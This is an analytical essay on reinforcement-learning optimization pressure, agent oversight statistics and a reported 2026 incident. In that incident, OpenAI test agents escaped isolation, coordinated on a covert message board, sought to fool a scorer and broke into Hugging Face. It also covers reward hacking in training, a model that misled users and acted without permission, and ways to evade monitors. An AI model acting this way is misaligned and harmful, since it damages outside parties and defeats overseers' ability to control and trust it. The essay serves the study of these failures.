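The best-of-n formula applies when every attempt starts from the same prompt, the system scores only complete answers, and rejected answers have no effect. Agents usually work under different conditions.

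Scoring partial work can greatly reduce the number of candidates needed. In blockwise best-of-n, the system chooses the best of n continuations for one stretch of text, then does the same for the next. According to Beirami and colleagues, this generally gives a similar balance of reward and KL to ordinary best-of-n with a tenth as many candidates. The upper limits on KL for each choice add up, so choosing the best of four continuations 100 times in a row can move the output by as much as 64 nats. This takes 400 short continuations, while ordinary best-of-n would need about 10²⁸ complete answers to go as far.

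An agent gets a similar advantage whenever it can tell that one part of a task has worked and keep that part. In the earlier example, each of five steps succeeded 1% of the time, so a complete solution appeared once in 10 billion attempts. An agent that can check each step and save its progress needs about 100 tries per step, or about 500 in total.

Sharing successful steps helps when no single agent has enough tries to be likely to finish alone. If each agent gets only 50 tries per run, an agent working alone will complete all five steps about once in 7,000 runs. The chance that any of 20 isolated agents succeeds is then about 0.3%. If the 20 agents share every successful step, they have 1,000 tries between them and a 97% chance of completing all five.

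Agents can also change their surroundings between attempts. Best-of-n discards the answers it rejects, but an agent's failed attempt may delete a file, send a message or leave behind a tool that a later attempt can use. Messages from other agents also enter the context in which the model chooses its next action. KL divergence compares two models in the same context, so a model with frozen weights can start behaving very differently when its context changes, while its divergence from the reference model stays at zero.

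### How much work agents do, and how much people check

The most detailed recent figures on agent use come from OpenAI's research staff. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled to 46%, and the time they spent working grew much faster. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (Infobae, 2026) reports that each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May. OpenAI defines an agent-workday as eight hours of continuous work (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, ixbt.com, 2026). By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

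As agents do more work, a person can watch a smaller share of it. In May, agents worked about four hours a day per researcher, and a researcher could in principle have watched all of it. In October, they worked about 46 hours a day per researcher, and a researcher who spent eight hours a day just watching could have seen less than a fifth of it.

Spending has also risen quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI, calculates the doubling time from OpenAI's usage valued at the prices customers pay. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work per day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Heavy users may be supervising agents very differently from the typical researcher.

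OpenAI's agents still need a good deal of help, and how much depends on the task. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. TechRadar adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in an earlier set of OpenAI data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also cautions that some of the rise in success rates may come from researchers changing which tasks they give to agents rather than from better models.

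There is less evidence about OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, reports that weekly requests per active business user grew 3.5-fold for the company's large reasoning models and 1.4-fold for all its models between April 20 and November 22. The large reasoning models typically work longer on each problem, so inference compute per user probably grew faster than total requests per user. But a request can be a single question or the start of a long agent session, and the study doesn't measure how much people supervised either.

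Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures supervision more directly, both in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and in its public API, through which other companies build their own agents. In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. At the 99.9th percentile, turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and product improvements contributed, along with better models.

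By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is per turn. If experienced users' turns contain at least twice as many actions, they interrupt no more often per action than new users do.

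The study tracks interventions over time only for Anthropic's own employees. From August to December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen partly because the agent needed fewer corrections.

Among agents that other companies had built through the API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications and often couldn't see safeguards outside the conversation, so people may have reviewed some of the work later.

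People are therefore probably approving a smaller share of agents' actions, most clearly among experienced users and on complex tasks. It is harder to tell whether overall oversight is falling, because people can also supervise by interrupting, reviewing finished work or running automated monitors. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This restraint is useful, but it depends on training the agent to stop, and rewards for passing a final test can discourage stopping.

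### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a working attack on a particular piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

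Some of the agents found they could leave messages for each other through a shared server that supplied software packages. More than 50 joined this improvised message board within a few hours. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents reached the internet, used login credentials that people had accidentally made public, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

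Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that serves as proof of success in every ExploitGym task, so they did not need Hugging Face to find the answers. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the text, and spent days looking for a way to fool that check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack grew out of this work and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as they know, OpenAI had never built the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

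OpenAI describes the motive somewhat differently, as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts may partly describe different stages, since agents were asking on the message board for test materials from Hugging Face several days before the attack. The outside investigators' account of the attack itself is more specific, based on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning. However, there was far too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they disclose any removal that was important to their conclusions.

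Many of the agents were working on tasks that they could not complete honestly. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Several restraints were missing. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. It had also left out the instructions and automated reviewer it uses in its coding product. The agents shared access to a server that did not keep their activity separate, and no person approved their actions. In preliminary tests after the incident, adding the product's usual instructions and software made agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. The automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI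 checked.

People also missed chances to stop the agents. During training in May, agents had already used the same server to exchange messages and reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this. On June 27, a security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The server failed a week later, and OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, a day before agents set up the new message board. OpenAI first detected suspicious activity from the later attack on July 19, six days after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

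### Strong search or ordinary persistence?

The agents in this incident seem to have been searching hard for reward, because they kept trying to improve the score after they had given up on the task. They formed teams, divided up the work and tried to alter records that they thought the scorer would read. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Wijk and colleagues found altered passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. A habit of trying again doesn't explain these attempts to hide how an agent got its answer.

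Training had also rewarded some of this conduct. OpenAI describes one training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup to get the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Unauthorized communication stayed about as common, but agents increasingly used it for serious purposes, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share.

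The other reading is that persistent agents met impossible tasks in a badly isolated test. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. It also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, so inference compute seems to have contributed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it explored what it could do. He said this a month before the outside investigators published their findings about the scorer.

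It is hard to judge from the incident whether these agents were reward optimizers in Alex Turner's sense, meaning that they would rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. Agents with impossible tasks never had that choice, because they could not do the task. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own score to get information for the group, which doesn't fit a simple picture of each agent maximizing its own reward. But agents that had already seen the secret text expected the scorer to disqualify them, so some may have thought they had little to lose.

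The training record supports the local view, in which RL entrenches whatever earned reward, more than a general search for reward. Cheating, probing the surroundings and using improvised channels had all appeared in training before July. The internal model that drove most of the activity had trained while agents could reach the internet and a message board through the shared server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. This suggests that differences in training mattered more than size, although OpenAI has not tested this by training a similar model without those rewards.

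As far as OpenAI has disclosed, nobody had rewarded hundreds of agents for working together for days against another company. Sharing attempts helps explain how familiar habits could add up to that. Wijk and colleagues report that agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them took risks for the group. A model that stays fairly close to its training can therefore take part in a search that goes much further, if it has enough time, feedback and other agents to work with. Keeping each model close to its reference model would not prevent this unless the reference model would also refuse to take part.

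### How common is this kind of conduct?

Most agents in the test did not join the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which 1,200 (about 1% to 6%) joined the board and at most about 3.5% took part in the attack. These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because a fifth of the tasks had never been solved and the usual safeguards were off. Agents also had to find the board before they could join, so the percentages may understate how many would have joined if all of them had found it.

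According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many runs there were and how many gave agents an opportunity to misbehave.

Even a low rate can matter when a company runs many agents. If 3% of agents with impossible tasks behaved this way and safeguards cut that rate a hundredfold, about three out of 10,000 such agents would still do it. In July, a single agent started the message board that hundreds of others later used to organize the attack. So the chance that any one agent misbehaves is a poor guide to the danger when agents can find and use each other's work.

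## What new limits have developers placed on training and release?

Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some of their reinforcement learning (RL), and OpenAI has held back a nearly finished model and published guidelines for safer training. Most of the new limits correct which behavior training rewards or contain models that misbehave. They compensate for the weakened restraints on training but do little to reduce the amount of RL or keep a model near its starting point.

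### Pauses and restarts

The pauses began after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked another company.

| Period in 2026 | Company | What stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From July | OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet-connected tools |
| Two weeks, announced August 18 | OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for deployment |
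| Until August 28 | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run |
| Several weeks, announced August 31 | Anthropic | Its higher-risk RL environments |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons for the August measures. OpenAI wanted time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It held back the largest run so that it could collect evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended. It also had early signs that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking ability.

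Anthropic's pause had more to do with the reward used in training. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's announcement, Anthropic stopped its riskiest RL because of what its models were learning to do from the training data.

OpenAI paused RL training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet during training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it restarted RL on October 1 after an 11-day pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the new defenses, and it repaired the flaws they found. These were previously unknown software flaws that let the agents escape sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed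 to be isolated from.

### Changing what training rewards

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of finished models.

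Several of the guidelines apply directly to the optimization. One is to have AI agents and people review training data so that tasks don't reward hacks. Tasks with no honest solution are especially harmful because every rewarded attempt is an exploit, even if the model exploits a flaw only once in 1,000 attempts. If the model also solved the task honestly 10% of the time, exploits would make up only about 1% of rewarded attempts.

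However, very hard tasks can look impossible. If a model solves a task honestly once in 10,000 attempts, a thousand attempts will include no honest solution about 90% of the time. A developer that removes every task that looks impossible also loses some of the difficult problems it needs for further progress.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study in which Qi and colleagues (2026) kept the bad tasks in and trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but the researchers could get it to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and placing a grader in plain view. These results fit the local view and suggest that cleaning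 up tasks would remove a source of bad behavior.

Another guideline is to adjust graders to penalize exploits. Suppose an undetected exploit scores 1, a detected one scores −c, and an honest failure scores 0. If the grader detects a share d of exploits, cheating scores (1 − d) − d·c on average, which is lower than an honest failure only if c is greater than (1 − d)/d.

| Share of exploits detected | Penalty needed to make cheating worse than failing |
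| --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 9 |

The first two rates are for OpenAI's GPT-4o monitor, with and without access to the model's reasoning. Under the guidelines, automated graders can't see that reasoning, so their detection rate may be closer to the lower figure. A penalty also favors exploits that are hard to detect. With a penalty of 1, an exploit that the grader detects 90% of the time gets an average reward of −0.8, and one that it detects 10% of the time gets 0.8. At β = 0.2, the formula for the best policy gives a ratio of the second exploit to the first that is about 3,000 times the ratio in the reference model.

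OpenAI tries to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning. This weakens the graders' detection, but OpenAI accepts that because it wants the reasoning to stay readable for monitors. When Baker and colleagues added a reasoning monitor to the reward, light optimization improved both ability and alignment, but under heavier optimization the model learned to hide its intent. OpenAI has since disclosed that graders accidentally saw the reasoning in some of the RL for recent models. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor.

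The guidelines also call for tests of alignment during training, checks on whether models recognize that they are being tested, and thresholds that block a run from continuing. A threshold can end a run before heavier optimization does more damage, but repeated testing also selects for models that pass. If each misaligned model has a 5% chance of passing, and a developer adjusts the training and retests after each failure, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten misaligned models will pass. A model that recognizes the test may be more likely to pass.

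Developers can also use RL to reinforce the behavior they want. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a June 2026 experiment. In an otherwise ordinary RL run, OpenAI's researchers included a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks covering areas such as deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking. The effect of RL therefore depends heavily on what it rewards, and a better reward can reduce hacking without reducing optimization pressure.

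### Containing what training produces

Isolation and monitoring limit the damage a model can do, but they don't change the reward. Blocking internet access prevents training from reinforcing some tricks, such as copying an answer from a website, but training can still reinforce other shortcuts that work inside the sandbox.

OpenAI monitors the model with detectors that inspect its internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to other AI models, which examine the model's reasoning and actions more closely. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages human responders, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

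Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is a large improvement on July, although OpenAI already knew what had happened when it designed the system.

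According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside groups METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's safeguards during a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

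Monitoring can also become part of the optimization. If a developer discards every attempt that a monitor flags, training reinforces only the attempts that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would give the model some incentive to hide its intent, as would a grader that reads it.

Other guidelines restore some human control over training, though not over each action. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each be able to veto a run. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to write training data or grade other models, since its faults could spread that way.

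Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, thinks the guidelines are far better than current practice but doubts they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also treat attempted misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would help with optimization pressure in particular, because a blocked attempt still shows what the model learned in training.

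OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. So while RL is changing the model, OpenAI relies heavily on safeguards that do not reduce optimization pressure.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive and sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model was not among those whose training it had paused the week before.

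One would expect rewards for finished work to produce both faults, since such rewards discourage stopping and may also favor leaving an unsolved problem out of a report. But OpenAI has not shown that they were the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company still planned to investigate the root cause, and hoped to keep the same base model and apply more RL that rewards the correct behavior.

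That plan suggests OpenAI thought post-training could fix the problem, but it doesn't prove that post-training caused it. Reusing an expensive base model also makes sense whatever the cause. A clearer test would compare versions of GPT-6.1 from before and after RL, then repeat the RL run with different tasks and graders. Even if RL was responsible, the cause might be a few badly scored tasks rather than the amount of RL.

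Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its next Astra model. According to the main findings, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The large regressions that stopped GPT-6.1 were apparently gone, but a milder form of the reporting problem remained.

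An outside test produced more favorable results. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, found that GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model it tested. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the rate was 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Differences this large suggest that developers' choices matter a lot. But GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes tests more often than its predecessor, so its rate in real work could be higher.

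### Shared limits on log-perplexity

Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures with a proposal for industry-wide limits. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it. One requirement might be a successor to today's monitoring of a model's reasoning.

Pachocki does not give a number for the limit, but he expects further transformative abilities, and more trouble auditing models for alignment, at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70. The model behind OpenAI's mathematics results is at 0.76. Moving from there to 0.69 would raise the typical probability of the correct token only from about 47% to 50%, but the drop in log-perplexity would be almost half as large as the drop from GPT-4, at 0.91, to that model.

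The main objection is that log-perplexity leaves out post-training, as Pachocki acknowledges. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 on this measure despite being far more capable, so a limit at that level would not have restricted the RL behind the difference. A limit on pretraining could even increase optimization pressure, because a developer that reached it would have to look for further gains in RL, inference compute and other later methods.

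The conditions for exceeding the limit could cover some of what the number leaves out. In a later proposal, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest that the criteria for the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Post-training can make models harder to monitor, so a developer would have to account for its effects. But the condition would apply only when a company wanted to exceed the limit, so RL below it would remain unrestricted.

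Choosing the number would also be difficult. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible log-perplexity. If it were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same move would remove about 17%. Equal drops in log-perplexity could therefore represent very different advances. OpenAI's figures come from private code, so outsiders can't check them. A developer could also stay within a limit by training less on code while improving at other things.

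### What outside assessors may find out

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, will examine the question most relevant to optimization pressure. The first of the four claims it will assess is that "Training did not incentivize subversion", meaning that training did not reward models for covertly working against their developers' intentions. The other claims are that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

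thezvi quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, which would take the work into March 2027. For the first stage, they will have access to selected models, checkpoints from training, relevant training data and records of changes made during training. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detection. With this access, it could check whether a model's bad behavior became more common after training rewarded it, which outsiders can't do with a finished product.

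OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

METR will examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest RL run to date. It can test checkpoints from the run and read the model's attempts, so it might be able to track how hacking changes over a full frontier run. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

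Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors can't see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the arrangement as a retreat from the promise. Even this limited access should give outsiders better evidence about training than they have had before.

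### Costs and enforcement

Because of these limits, OpenAI gave up a planned release and, by its own account, accepted "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, so a fixed budget for generating and monitoring attempts allows about 17% fewer attempts. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain told the Wall Street Journal that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

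These delays are small next to the recent growth in training compute. OpenAI's two reinforcement learning pauses in August and September lasted about 25 days in total. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew fourfold a year, a rate at which it would grow about 10% in 25 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, equivalent to about 17% growth at the same rate. It says the decision had nothing to do with any security incident.

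The companies also decide for themselves when a limit applies and when it ends. OpenAI resumed RL after each pause once it judged its own safeguards sufficient, and it can revise its guidelines at any time. Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce the limits they propose. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

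OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. That is a good argument for enforcing such standards, and also a reason to doubt that voluntary limits will last, because a company that falls behind has more reason to relax them.
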